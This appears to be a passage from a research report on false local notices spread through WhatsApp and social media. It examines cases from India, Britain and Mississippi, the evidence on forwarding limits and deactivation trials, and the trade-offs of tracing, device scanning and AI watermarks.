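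How much cheaper writing increases the number of such notices depends on what else the hoaxer has to do. Let w be the time needed to write a notice for one district and a the time needed to get it into a group there. If a model reduces the writing time to almost nothing, the hoaxer can cover more districts in the same time by a factor of:

(w + a) / a

If writing and access each take half an hour, that factor is 2. If writing still takes half an hour but access takes three hours, it is about 1.17, so the model adds only 17%. These times are invented, but they show why both sides could be right about different cases. Faster writing matters most to someone who already has access to many groups, such as a party organiser or the owner of a large list of phone numbers.

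Software could also reduce the time needed to gain access, since a hoaxer could join public groups automatically, as researchers do. But many districts may have no public group to join.

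## Case reports of false local notices

Unlike counts and surveys, news reports of hoaxes can show who acted on a false notice, how soon officials denied it and, sometimes, where it came from. The cases below run from 2018 to December 2026. The early ones predate ChatGPT's release in 2022, and officials attribute two of the later ones to AI.

### Kidnapping rumours in India

In 2018 many Indians received WhatsApp warnings that gangs were coming to steal children. A Reuters report carried by ARY News (2018) describes a text claiming that 400 child traffickers were arriving in Bengaluru, a city in southern India. A mob there killed a 26-year-old construction worker from another state as he walked along the road. BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp — And Destroyed A Village* reports that in June a crowd of hundreds killed two men passing through a village in Karbi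 Anglong, in the east. Another mob killed five men in Dhule, in the western state of Maharashtra.

Death counts vary slightly. The data journalism group IndiaSpend counted 33 deaths and at least 99 injuries between January 2017 and 5 July 2018, as reported in Business Standard's *Child-lifting rumours caused 69 mob attacks, 33 deaths in last 18 months* (2018). Eight of the 69 attacks happened in 2017 and the rest in the first half of 2018. The BBC's *Social media rumours in India* used English-language reports to verify 31 deaths over two years.

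The people who spread the warnings made very little of the material themselves. The best-known item was a film of two men on a motorbike snatching a child from a street. The Hindu reports that an advertising agency in Karachi, Pakistan, made it for free to promote child safety, using mostly its own staff as actors. According to The Express Tribune, the film ends with the men bringing the child back and unfurling a banner about how quickly a kidnapper can take a child. Without that ending, the film looks like a real kidnapping.

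Police in one area blamed another video, which showed photographs of dead children laid out in rows while a voice told parents to watch for child snatchers. The photographs were real, but the hoaxer had added a false explanation. Pulitzer Center's *How WhatsApp Fuels Fake News and Violence* found that the children were not victims of any Indian gang.

These warnings circulated for about a week before the killings that the Pulitzer Center describes, long enough for villagers to start expecting kidnappers. The warnings named nobody, so someone still had to decide that a particular stranger was a kidnapper.

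On 13 July 2018, five men stopped to take selfies beside a pond near Murki, a village in the southern Indian state of Karnataka, shortly after driving past some children. Three villagers let down the men's tyres and accused them of kidnapping. Dozens more people arrived, some with pickaxes. Police said someone posted photos and videos of the five men in a WhatsApp group with 180 members (Firstpost, *Bidar lynching*). The crowd killed one of them, Mohammad Azam. A survivor told the reporter Deepthi Bathini that the attackers kept demanding to know how many children the men had kidnapped (*How WhatsApp helped turn an Indian village into a lynch mob*).

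The pictures in that group were genuine, but the accusation that went with them was false. A chatbot could have written the text about 400 traffickers in seconds, but it would have been no use to a person filming at the pond. The group was useful because its members lived close enough to come.

In Murki and elsewhere, the just-in-case sharing that Paris and Pasquetto describe harmed strangers, not the villagers who passed on the warning, so the villagers could feel they had only been careful.

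Despite WhatsApp's encryption, police in Balaghat district were able to trace three men circulating a false message. Officers joined several local groups, found the men there and arrested them. The men had passed the message on but may not have written it.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, discusses the killings alongside a wider rise in vigilante violence since 2014, including at least 29 deaths connected with the protection of cows, which many Hindus hold sacred. This background matters when comparing the case with other hoaxes, because in a place with no habit of mob justice the same message would probably have led to worried parents and a crowded school gate. But a trend that had been building since 2014 does not easily explain the jump from eight attacks in a year to about 60 in six months, so the rumours probably contributed too.

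### The Metro Bank rumour

In May 2019 a WhatsApp message urged anyone with an account or safety deposit box at Metro Bank, a small British bank, to empty it, saying the bank was facing "a lot of financial difficulties". On Saturday 11 May, dozens of customers queued at the branch in Harrow, north-west London, to take out cash and jewellery. Staff were baffled, according to Business Insider's *A false rumor on WhatsApp started a run on a London bank* (2019).

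The story had grown by then. An employee said people believed that the bank would not open on Monday, and that it would seize the contents of any box they had not emptied by closing time on Saturday. Forwarding makes exact copies, so somebody must have added these details in a new message or by word of mouth. A skilled hoaxer might have added the same deadline and threat of loss on purpose.

Business Insider points out that British bank accounts carry a guarantee, so well-informed customers had little reason to queue for their savings. The detail about the safe deposit boxes probably mattered because the guarantee does not cover their contents.

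The bank was also in real trouble. In January it had admitted a large accounting error, and it was about to ask investors for £350 million. Euromoney's *WhatsApp pours fuel on Metro Bank's PR fire* argues that the message spread panic because people already doubted the bank. This is the second form of Allport and Postman's ambiguity, distrust of the news that does exist, since the denial had to come from the bank that had got its accounts wrong.

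Nobody has identified the rumour's author. The employee thought it started around Slough, west of London. The Week's *Metro Bank* cites a *Financial Times* report in which an unnamed source close to the bank traced it to a small local Asian community whose members tended to keep their wealth in deposit boxes. Both accounts fit a rumour that began in closed groups of people who knew one another, and the queues stayed mostly in west London.

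The bank had issued a denial by Monday 13 May, two days after the queues, but it didn't reach everyone or didn't convince them. The following Thursday, Euromoney's columnist heard a young man at traffic lights joke to his friends that he knew the bank's head of liquidity and that the bank had just gone into liquidation.

It is less clear how much harm the rumour did. The report that muggers robbed some customers on their way home with their jewellery is second-hand, since the employee heard it from police. The bank's shares fell by about 11% on the Monday, which Euromoney blames on the message. Business Insider calls the fall largely a coincidence, driven by investors' doubts about the fundraising. Those doubts are the better explanation, because the bank's market value was only £490 million and it was about to issue £350 million in new shares.

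One version of the rumour was that "the bank may be shut down or going bankrupt". A chatbot asked to tidy up this vague, hedged sentence would probably have made it firmer, as in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, but people queued without any such rewriting.

### A railway bridge in Lancaster

At 23:23 on 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District, in north-west England. Some residents feared a nuclear disaster at the nearby Heysham power station, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Did the earth move for you* (2025). A picture of Carlisle Bridge, which carries the railway through Lancaster, then appeared on social media, showing part of the bridge's wall collapsed and rubble on the ground.

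Abo Marq (2025), in *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*, reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, learned of the picture at 00:30 and stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it. They found no damage, and the line had fully reopened by about 02:00. The stoppage affected 32 passenger and freight trains, some as far away as Scotland. Most trains at that hour are freight or sleeper services, so few passengers noticed.

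Making the picture, posting it and bringing it to the railway's attention therefore took at most 67 minutes. During that time, many people had felt the earthquake but didn't yet know what damage it had done. The rumours that Prasad collected after the Bihar earthquake also came from places where people had felt the shock but there was no damage.

The picture was false, because the bridge was intact. The evidence that AI made it is good but incomplete. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the rail minister, Lord Hendy, called it AI-generated without qualification. Five days earlier, the law firm CMS had written in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that its origin was unverified and that people suspected AI. The BBC ran the picture through a chatbot, which found signs of AI generation. Naomi Owusu, who runs a digital publishing company, noticed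 that the fallen stones looked too fresh and that a metal fence was missing, but added that no single detail proved anything. A clumsy human editor could equally have caused those faults. The British Transport Police did not investigate, so nobody has established who made the picture or how.

Lord Hendy's answer also suggests that the quality of the picture mattered little. Network Rail treated the image like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public, and it responds to such reports by slowing or stopping trains and sending staff to look. The rule for forwarding a warning just in case applies here with larger stakes. If a train on a collapsed bridge would be 1,000 times as bad as a ninety-minute closure, the railway should stop trains once the chance of damage passes one in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Nearly any specific report on the night of an earthquake would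 meet that threshold, with or without a photograph.

The picture may have mattered more at an earlier step, by persuading people online that the damage was worth sharing or reporting. It is unknown how many of them would have done so after reading only a sentence about it.

Owusu thought operators needed a clear process for confirming such images before acting. Lord Hendy described staff stopping trains while colleagues check cameras, drivers' reports and sensors on the structure. Waiting for confirmation would prevent some needless closures but leave trains running over a bridge that might be damaged. Stopping trains first was also practical for the railway because its engineers could settle the question in an hour and a half, whereas few residents' groups have engineers to send.

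### Two forgeries in the name of Mississippi's governor

Mississippi offers something close to a matched pair, with two forged notices in the name of the same governor, Tate Reeves, six years apart.

In September 2020 a forged letter appeared on Facebook announcing that Mississippi's mask rule would end at the beginning of October. It carried a portrait of Governor Tate Reeves, the state seal and a false signature. The English was poor, and one line ordered businesses to "take down all facemasks must be worn on or in they establishments". O'Rourke (2020) reported in *Fake mask letter from Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spreads on social media*, for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that some Facebook users celebrated anyway. They wanted the news to be true, and it was plausible because the real rule was due to expire on 30 September unless Reeves extended it.

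The state's emergency agency denied the letter on Sunday 27 September, ten days after the date written on it. It is unknown when the forger posted it, so the real delay may have been much shorter. According to an Associated Press report in Jackson Free Press' *Mississippi* (2020), the agency's spokeswoman saw the letter on Facebook and decided to debunk it. Colleagues then posted a copy with "FAKE" across it in red. If the letter had stayed in closed groups, she would have had to wait for a member to tell her.

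The 2026 forgery was an advisory claiming to ban or limit trail rides, horseback gatherings, bonfires and other large outdoor events from 1 January 2027. SuperTalk Mississippi's *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (2026) reported the state Department of Public Safety's warning on 2 December. Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (2026), an entry in an online register of AI incidents, describes the forgery's state seals, agency identifiers, fabricated signature and QR code.

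The register marks the case as confirmed, its term for cases where a company, an official or a court has made a statement. The department called the document AI-generated. But the register's entry relies on a single local news report, and according to the register, nobody has reported who made the document or which tool they used. A competent person with an office computer could also produce a neat forgery with the right seals, so the evidence that AI was used is mostly the department's statement.

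Forgers could get nearly everything on that list without AI. The 2020 forger had a seal and a signature. Another Mississippi hoax used text messages with a state logo and a QR code to demand payment for invented traffic violations, and Mississippi Free Press' *Text scam targets Mississippians with fake MDPS traffic violation collection notices* doesn't mention AI. In a hoax about the 2025–26 hunting season, somebody set up a social media account that looked like the wildlife department's and announced that hunters could use bait on all public land. The account's name made the announcement convincing, and SuperTalk Mississippi's *Wildlife officials urge public to ignore fake social media post* also reports no use of AI.

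A model could have given the 2026 advisory correct English. How much that mattered depends on how many readers ignored the 2020 letter because of errors like "in they establishments," and nobody counted them.

The QR code also suggests fraud as a motive, since a fraudster can profit if some readers scan the code and type in their details. The department told people not to scan it. It is not publicly known where the code led, so fraud is only a reasonable guess.

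The traffic hoax is the only case with a precise time for the denial. A recipient alerted the department at about 10:30 on a Monday morning, and it published a warning at 11:00. That was a very fast response, but the messages may have been arriving for hours or days before the recipient complained.

### Election messages in Thane

In August 2026 some residents of Thane, a district next to Mumbai, received WhatsApp messages in the name of India's Election Commission. The messages said that the recipient's name and their father's did not match in the voter records, and that they should contact a private phone number to correct this. *Thane Collector Warns Citizens Against Fake Election Commission WhatsApp Messages* (Azmi, 2026) reported that the district administration warned the public on 17 August that the messages were fraudulent.

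Officials were revising the electoral roll at the time of the hoax, so voters had reason to expect questions about their details. Only the Commission's local representatives, known as booth level officers, had authority to ask such questions.

Unlike a boil-water notice, each message concerned only its recipient, who had no reason to forward it to a parents' group. Its reproduction number would be close to zero, and its reach would depend almost entirely on how many phones the senders contacted. A program that sends messages automatically is more useful for this kind of hoax than one that writes well, because the same text can go to everybody.

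Wording may still have mattered more in Thane than in a residents' group, because the message came from a stranger and the reader could judge it only by the Commission's name and the text. A language model might also help someone reply convincingly in Marathi or Hindi when a worried voter contacts the private number. The administration's warning didn't mention AI, but that is weak evidence that nobody used it, because AI is hard to detect in a short text.

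### What AI added

The Lancaster picture showed a particular local bridge with damage it had never suffered, within about an hour of the event that made the damage believable. Earlier hoaxers would have found this difficult. In 2018, people spreading kidnapping rumours had to use existing footage, and the Karachi film worked because its street could pass for one in India. According to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025), a hoaxer now needs only a photo of the real bridge and a request to a tool such as ChatGPT to make it look as if it is falling down. A skilled photo editor could have produced the same picture years ago, but few pranksters have the skill to do so, and fewer would have finished by half past midnight.

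The Northgate prankster could use a machine-generated picture of water company vans outside the local pumping station, with the right logo on the vans and the right houses behind them, to answer a neighbour who asks whether anyone has seen anything.

These cases offer much less evidence that AI makes written notices more convincing. People in Harrow queued because of a hedged sentence, and Mississippians cheered a letter with broken grammar. Both groups had their own reasons to accept the message, as did the resentful wartime families that Allport and Lepkin studied. All the hoaxers also benefited from their timing. The Lancaster prankster exploited an earthquake, and the fraudsters in Thane exploited a revision of the voter roll. AI shortens the time it takes to exploit such events.

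No report describes any of these hoaxers using a model to write many versions of a notice or to adapt one to many districts. But reporters might well miss such a hoax, because they would have to compare local papers from different districts to see the pattern. Each district would see one ordinary false notice, its officials would deny it, and a local paper might cover it briefly.

### Why the cases give no rates

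These cases are on record because journalists and officials noticed them, and AI attracts their attention. 1News in New Zealand covered the Lancaster closure in *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), although the closure lasted only an hour and a half in the middle of the night. A handmade fake would probably not have received coverage so far away.

Counts based on news reports can be distorted if newspapers cover AI-made notices more often than handmade ones. Suppose 1,000 handmade notices and 100 AI-made ones circulate in a year, and newspapers report 1% of the handmade notices and 20% of the AI-made ones. Readers would see 10 handmade cases and 20 AI-made ones, and might conclude that AI makes most false notices, although it makes only one in eleven.

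The way cases are found also affects what they suggest about how false notices spread. Both notices that officials attribute to AI came to light on open social media, where officials can see them. Full Fact's AI cases, discussed earlier, were selected in a similar way. If a false notice went round Northgate's closed groups for three days and then expired, a reporter would have nothing to find.

The severity of the outcomes can't be compared either. Handmade rumours led to killings in India, while the AI picture in Lancaster delayed some freight trains. The outcomes differ because the subjects and places differ, and because newspapers cover handmade rumours mainly when something terrible follows.

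| Case | False claim | Likely origin | Route | Official denial | What people did | Evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2018 | Gangs are stealing children | Unknown; reused a Pakistani film and unrelated photographs | WhatsApp groups | By police; timing unclear | Mobs killed more than 30 people in 2017 and 2018 | None; before chatbots |
| Metro Bank, 2019 | The bank is failing and will seize deposit boxes | Probably a local community in or near west London | WhatsApp, then Twitter | Within two days of the queues | Dozens queued to empty accounts and boxes | None; before chatbots |
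| Mississippi letter, 2020 | The governor has ended the mask rule | Unknown forger | Facebook | Ten days after the date on the letter; posting date unknown | Some users celebrated | None; before chatbots |
| Lancaster, 2025 | An earthquake has damaged a railway bridge | Unknown prankster | Social media | About 90 minutes after the railway heard | The railway stopped trains; 32 services affected | A minister called it AI-generated; maker and tool unknown |
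| Thane, 2026 | The recipient's voter record contains an error | Unknown fraudsters | WhatsApp and other messaging apps | 17 August; start date unknown | Some recipients reported the messages | None reported, but a chatbot is possible |
| Mississippi advisory, 2026 | The governor is restricting outdoor events | Unknown; the QR code suggests fraud | Social media | By 2 December; start date unknown | Unknown | A state department called it AI-generated; maker and tool unknown |

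## Evidence on limits and settings inside the apps

WhatsApp can't read a false notice, but it can make one harder to pass on and give group administrators more control over what members post. Some governments want apps to go further and trace messages to their authors or check them on the phone. Most of these measures would target how a message spreads rather than how it is worded, so they would affect a neighbour's clumsy warning and a chatbot's polished one in much the same way.

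### Forwarding limits since 2018

In July 2018, soon after the killings in India, WhatsApp began testing a limit of 20 chats per forward worldwide and five in India (Fortune, 2018). It also removed the quick-forward button beside pictures and videos in India, where it said people forwarded more than anywhere else. WhatsApp lowered the worldwide limit to five in January 2019 and introduced stricter rules for forwarded messages in 2020 and 2022.

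WhatsApp has also let groups grow. When the limit of five chats arrived, a group could hold only 256 people. Multiplying the number of groups by the largest group size gives the most people one act of forwarding could reach:

| Period | Chats per forward, for a message already forwarded once | Largest group | Most people reached in one go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 | 256 | About 65,500 |
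| July 2018, outside India | 20 | 256 | 5,120 |
| January 2019 | 5 | 256 | 1,280 |
| End of 2022 | 5, of which one may be a group | 1,024 | 1,028 |
| Late 2026 | 5, of which one may be a group | 1,500 | 1,504 |

By this measure, larger groups have offset the 2022 rule. The ceiling for a highly forwarded message has risen from 256 people in April 2020 to 1,500. But few groups are close to full. Daniels, in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*, put most Brazilian groups at about six people.

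All the limits work by making forwarding take more effort, as MacRumors (2020) noted when the one-chat limit arrived. This probably deters people who forward out of habit more than hoaxers who are willing to spend time spreading a message.

The strictest limit also takes effect late in a message's spread. In the earlier example of a notice that reaches 63 groups in five steps, only the copies arriving at the last step carry the double arrow. The 2022 rule matters more for a local notice because it applies from the first forwarded copy. However, the company's best-known evidence concerns the 2020 limit.

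### What the 70% figure counts

WhatsApp announced the one-chat limit on 7 April 2020. Less than three weeks later, the company said that highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% worldwide, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020). A spokesperson gave a similar figure in Vaid's *How do Indians navigate WhatsApp misinformation?* (2025), saying the limits have reduced the spread of such messages "by over 70%". The spokesperson also described the 2022 rule but gave no figure for it.

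The original statement was about the number of messages sent, not the number of people reached. Suppose a Northgate resident used to receive the same viral message in three groups. If two of the copies disappear, the count falls by two-thirds, but she still sees the message.

The rule itself could also have directly caused much of the fall. If people had been forwarding each viral message to an average of 3.3 chats at a time and now send it to one, the number sent drops by 70% even if they are as keen to forward as before. That would still be a real reduction in copies, but it would not show whether people had become more careful.

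When WhatsApp announced the limit, it said forwarding had increased significantly in the preceding weeks, as the pandemic took hold. Some of that increase might have faded without a new rule, so the starting point of the comparison matters too. Neither version of the claim specifies which dates the company compared.

The count also leaves out anything the app doesn't recognise as highly forwarded, so a message that someone copies and pastes to avoid the limit would be counted as a success for the limit. Melo and colleagues concluded from their Brazilian data that people can easily get round the restrictions, but they studied political groups, whose members may try harder than parents in a school group would.

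The count also does not separate false messages from true ones. Going by the Colombian data described earlier, a limit on all highly forwarded items there would hold back about two pieces of local news for every falsehood.

WhatsApp could have tested its limits more convincingly. From July 2018 to January 2019, the limit was five chats in India and 20 in other countries, which allows a comparison, although India differs from other countries in many ways. The 2022 rule reached test users in stages, first on Android and a month later on iPhones, according to WABetaInfo. If the company had chosen at random which accounts got the rule first, it could have compared the two groups over the same weeks by counting how many different people received a viral message, including pasted copies that users reported.

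The evidence suggests that limits reduce forwarding, but it does not show how much they reduce the audience for falsehoods. The 2019 simulation, *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, suggests that limits mainly delay the spread of messages. Delay helps more against a false notice that expires within days than against a vaccine rumour, which can stay relevant for longer.

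Showing a false claim to fewer people may not reduce false beliefs, because people may already have firm views, hear the claim elsewhere, or judge it by how plausible it sounds, whether or not they have come across it before. Field experiments provide some evidence on this.

### Three weeks without media in Brazil

*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with WhatsApp users in the weeks before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Brazil depends on WhatsApp, so asking people to give it up altogether wasn't practical. The researchers instead paid them to avoid pictures, videos and audio, which carry most of the misinformation on the app.

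*The effects of WhatsApp on exposure to misinformation and political attitudes* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of people who used WhatsApp only on a phone and were recruited through Facebook adverts. Of the 1,135 people invited, 773 joined and 732 finished. One group turned off automatic downloads and agreed not to open any media for three weeks. The comparison group did the same for only three days, so both groups were made up of people willing to accept the task. Every week, participants sent a screenshot of the app's storage page, which would reveal large downloads.

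After the vote, everyone saw eight headlines, four true and four false, and said whether they had seen each one before and whether they thought it was true. One false headline claimed that a ballot would be annulled if the voter chose a president and left the other races blank.

People who avoided media recalled fewer of the false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations. If recall followed a bell curve, that would put the average participant at about the 35th percentile of the comparison group. They also recalled less of the true news, but the drop was smaller. They were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, no less politically polarised and no happier.

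Averages may hide differences between participants. Those who had said they received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received any became significantly worse. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, 2024) makes clear that the researchers hadn't originally planned these comparisons. Some differences between subgroups will appear by chance. If the pattern is real, the same restriction could help some Northgate residents and harm others.

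The lack of an average effect on belief is easy to overinterpret. With 732 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.2 standard deviations or larger. The effect one should expect is:

change in belief = change in exposure × effect of exposure on belief

If a rise of one standard deviation in exposure changes belief by 0.2 standard deviations, cutting exposure by 0.38 standard deviations would change belief by 0.38 × 0.2, or about 0.08, which is too small for the experiment to detect. The result rules out a large effect from three weeks of reduced exposure, but not a small one.

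### The 2024 trials in three countries

A larger set of trials followed before elections in India and South Africa in spring 2024 and in Brazil that autumn. Ventura and Tucker (2025), in *Deactivation Experiments*, report that 2,426 people enrolled and 2,220 finished. Some avoided media for four weeks. Others limited their use of WhatsApp to ten minutes a day, although Ventura and Tucker's presentation gives the limit as five. Comparison groups again followed the rules for three days.

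According to Ventura, all participants could earn $15 for completing surveys and uploading weekly screenshots, and those who kept to the four-week restrictions received another $45.

| | Brazil, 2022 | India, South Africa and Brazil, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 732 | 2,220 (653, 742 and 825) |
| Restriction | No media for three weeks | No media, or a daily time limit, for four weeks |
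| Recall of false rumours | Lower | Lower |
| Recall of true news | Lower, by a smaller margin | Lower |
| Accuracy of beliefs | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Political attitudes | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Wellbeing | No detectable change | Better |

The abstract of *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* also reports that participants saw fewer uncivil political discussions, and that wellbeing improved most among people who replaced WhatsApp with offline activities. Early results had shown no change in attitudes except in prejudice between groups in India, but the abstract reports no shift in attitudes.

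The second set of trials had three times as many people, so it is better evidence that belief accuracy barely changes, at least over a month. But both experiments relied on people to report what they remembered, and those paid to avoid media may have been more likely to say they hadn't seen something.

A limit of ten minutes a day is severe for someone who uses the app to arrange work, childcare and family visits, although the University of Maryland's *GEIS Affiliates Awarded Best Paper in Political Behavior at MPSA* describes the restrictions as modest. Getting people to keep to the limit cost up to $60 each. Participants also became less informed about real news, and a person who stops opening media misses photographs and voice messages from relatives as well as hoaxes.

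The trials are less informative about the Northgate notice than about political videos. Avoiding media does not keep a resident from seeing a typed message, which appears as soon as they open the chat. A time limit does affect text, but somebody with ten minutes to spend might well read the urgent warning and miss the correction posted an hour later. Beliefs about a local emergency may also be easier to change than beliefs about a presidential candidate, since most people have none until the notice arrives and would not form a false belief if they never saw it.

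### Settings for senders and administrators

WhatsApp has been adding controls that let people stop a message from being passed on. webindia123's *WhatsApp Restricted Chat rolls out to Beta users on Android and iOS* (2026) describes a feature with four restrictions on how people in a chat can handle its messages and media. Ziyauddin (2026) reported in *WhatsApp To Introduce View Once Text Message* that the company was developing texts that disappear after one reading and can't be copied, forwarded or screenshotted.

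These settings protect privacy, and a hoaxer who wants a notice to spread would leave them off. But a fraudster might use them. Each of the Thane messages about voter records needed only one reader, and a text that vanished after reading would leave the victim with nothing to show the police.

Group administrators can also delete a message for everyone, remove a member or allow only administrators to post. If the Northgate school group had used the last setting, the mother couldn't have posted the notice there, and the other mother, whose sister works for the water company, couldn't have replied that it was false. Deleting the notice would remove it from the school group but not from the building group to which the father has already forwarded it.

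*Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026) cites earlier research showing that administrators of public or close-knit groups typically avoid moderating, either because of family and social hierarchies or because there are too many messages. Nayak, Shahid and colleagues held hour-long sessions with 20 Indian administrators to study whether AI could help.

In the first part, each administrator asked Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp, to draft rules for a group and then refined them. In the second, they looked at mock-ups of a chatbot that, with the administrator's permission, would scan the group's messages, flag unsuitable ones, suggest new rules and send a weekly summary.

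Administrators of large, formal or semi-formal groups liked getting a full set of rules with little effort, including some they would have overlooked. Those who ran small groups of friends or family found written rules unnecessary or even harmful to their relationships. Administrators of both kinds of group worried about privacy and wanted to choose which tasks the AI handled. Many also wanted members to have a say in the rules.

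Residents' groups seem to be among those where AI help was welcome, but only one of the 20 administrators ran such a group. All 20 were aged 20 to 40 and had at least some college education. The study also didn't test a scanning tool in a real group, so it can't show whether such rules would reduce the number of falsehoods.

A rule could still help with the reluctance to correct people that Paris and Pasquetto found. If the group has agreed that emergency warnings need a link to the water company's website, an administrator can ask an older neighbour for the link without calling him a liar. But administrators can also use their powers against the person doing the correcting. A 19-year-old from Mumbai told Vaid that his family's group had removed him for pointing out disinformation.

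### Tracing a message to its author

Tracing would let an authority find out who first sent a message. WhatsApp's forwarding counter doesn't record senders, so the app would need to store additional data.

One way to identify a message's author is to attach their identity in sealed form to the message and every forward of it. The company or a court can open the seal if a recipient hands the message to the police. Another way is for the company to store a fingerprint of every message, a short code computed from its content, along with the account that first sent it. Police who have the text can compute its fingerprint and ask the company for the matching account. In both designs the company can identify an author without reading messages in advance.

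The argument for tracing is strongest when a message has led to violence. Police investigating the 2018 killings could arrest people who passed warnings on, but had little chance of finding the people who wrote them. Tracing might also deter pranksters who count on staying anonymous.

Privacy is the main objection. A system that can identify who wrote a hoax can also identify who wrote a leaked document or a joke about a minister. The app would have to store this information for everybody, because nobody knows in advance which message will matter. Daniels wrote that more than 90% of WhatsApp messages in Brazil had a single recipient, so most of the records would concern private conversations. Governments can already misuse what is on people's phones. Udupa and Wasserman describe officials at checkpoints in Cameroon's English-speaking regions demanding to look through passengers' messages.

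Tracing is also easy to defeat. The Northgate prankster could use a foreign phone number or copy the notice from another app. Changing a single character gives a text a new fingerprint, so if a model writes fifty versions of a notice, each has to be traced separately. Tracing would also identify a worried resident as the author of a half-heard warning that they typed up in good faith. The police in Balaghat managed without tracing by joining local groups.

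India has gone furthest in law. Its Information Technology Rules of 2021 require large messaging services to identify the "first originator" of a message when a court or authorised official orders it in cases involving certain serious offences, including those against public order. If the message came from abroad, the first person to send it within India counts as the originator. WhatsApp challenged the requirement in the Delhi High Court in 2021, and told the judges in 2024 that it would leave India if it had to break its encryption. In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to knowingly send a false message with intent to cause non-trivial harm. That could cover the Northgate prankster, but it gives police no new way to find him.

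### Scanning on the user's device

Encryption protects a message between phones, but the app on each phone has to handle the readable text. With device scanning, also known as client-side scanning, the app compares a message with a list of known items before sending it or after receiving it. A match could warn the user, block the message or send a report to the company.

Supporters argue that this could bring some of the protections of a public platform to private chats. The app could show fact-checkers' verdict beside the notice if they had already rejected it, and nobody else would need to learn of the match if the app warned only the user. *Meta outlines updated scam alert system coming to WhatsApp* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes planned alerts that keep to the app's privacy focus. Such alerts would suit the Thane messages, which asked people to contact a private number, better than they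 would suit a notice that only asks people to boil water.

Critics reply that an app that reports matches to anyone else no longer keeps messages between sender and recipient, even if the encryption still works. Users can't easily check what is on the list, and a government could press the company to add political material. Attackers might also study a list that reaches billions of phones to learn how to avoid detection, or add innocent items to it. Kiran Garimella told Vaid that any moderation could be misused in ways that compromise privacy, and warned against letting governments use misinformation as a reason to break encryption.

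Udupa and Wasserman put WhatsApp's traffic at 100 billion messages a day. At that volume, a scanner that wrongly flagged one message in a million would flag 100,000 innocent messages daily.

Scanning messages against a list of known hoaxes works particularly badly for false local notices. A new hoax won't be on the list, and it may expire before fact-checkers reach a verdict. Matching text also can't distinguish last spring's genuine boil-water notice from this week's false copy, so the scanner would need current information from the water company too. If a company published its warnings in a form that apps could read, a phone could privately check a notice against them. This would work only for suppliers that kept their records up to date.

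Current laws and proposals on scanning mostly concern child sexual abuse material, which is illegal regardless of when or where it is shared. Britain's Online Safety Act allows the regulator, Ofcom, to require services to use approved technology to look for it in private messages, but ministers said in 2023 that Ofcom would not use this power until such scanning was technically feasible. The European Commission proposed compulsory detection in 2022, but in November 2025 the member states' governments agreed a negotiating position without it. None of these measures would require an app to look for rumours.

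### Why watermarks help little with short texts

An AI watermark is a hidden pattern that shows a machine made something. In one common design for text, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model favours one half. A detector with the key counts how many words came from that half, which should be about 50% in human writing.

If a watermarked model draws 70% of its words from the favoured half, a 340-word article would contain 238 words from that half. Human writing would reach that count by chance less than once in a trillion attempts. In the 17-word Northgate notice, 70% is 12 words. People would use 12 or more by chance in about 7% of messages that length, and the detector would wrongly flag those messages.

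The real signal would probably be even weaker. The model can favour certain words only where several would do, and a boil-water notice leaves little choice because it has to mention water, boiling and a date.

A text watermark would survive forwarding or copying and pasting, because these preserve the exact words. It would be lost if a resident recorded the warning as a voice message or if someone translated it by hand. A hoaxer can also avoid it by using an open-weight model with no watermark. Because WhatsApp can't read the text, the detector would have to run on the phone, which would raise some of the same concerns as scanning.

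The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark machine-generated text so that software can detect it, as far as technically feasible. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote. The exemption could cover a chatbot that tidies up a resident's half-heard warning, but a genuine warning that a water company asked a chatbot to write from scratch would be marked.

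## Trials of fact-checks, corrections and training

Other countermeasures try to change what people do with a message after it arrives. Fact-checkers send out verdicts, neighbours reply with corrections, teachers run classes on misinformation, and chatbots answer questions about suspicious claims. Researchers have tested most of these in randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the help. The groups should otherwise be alike, so any later difference between them probably comes from the help. Few trials have run inside a messaging app, and most have used claims about health or politics rather than practical local news.

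### Fact-checks sent over WhatsApp

*Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) tested messages from Kubatana, a civil society organisation with about 27,000 WhatsApp newsletter subscribers, soon after Zimbabwe's government imposed a COVID-19 lockdown in 2020. Kubatana reached them through 133 broadcast lists, which deliver one message to many people as separate private chats. In each of two weeks, randomly chosen lists received a message on Monday and the others received it on Saturday. Kubatana sent everyone a short survey on Thursday, so half of the people who answered had received the information and half had not.

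The first message explained how the virus spreads and why distance matters, and the second debunked fake cures. People who received the message answered about 7 percentage points more factual questions correctly, an increase of 0.26 standard deviations.

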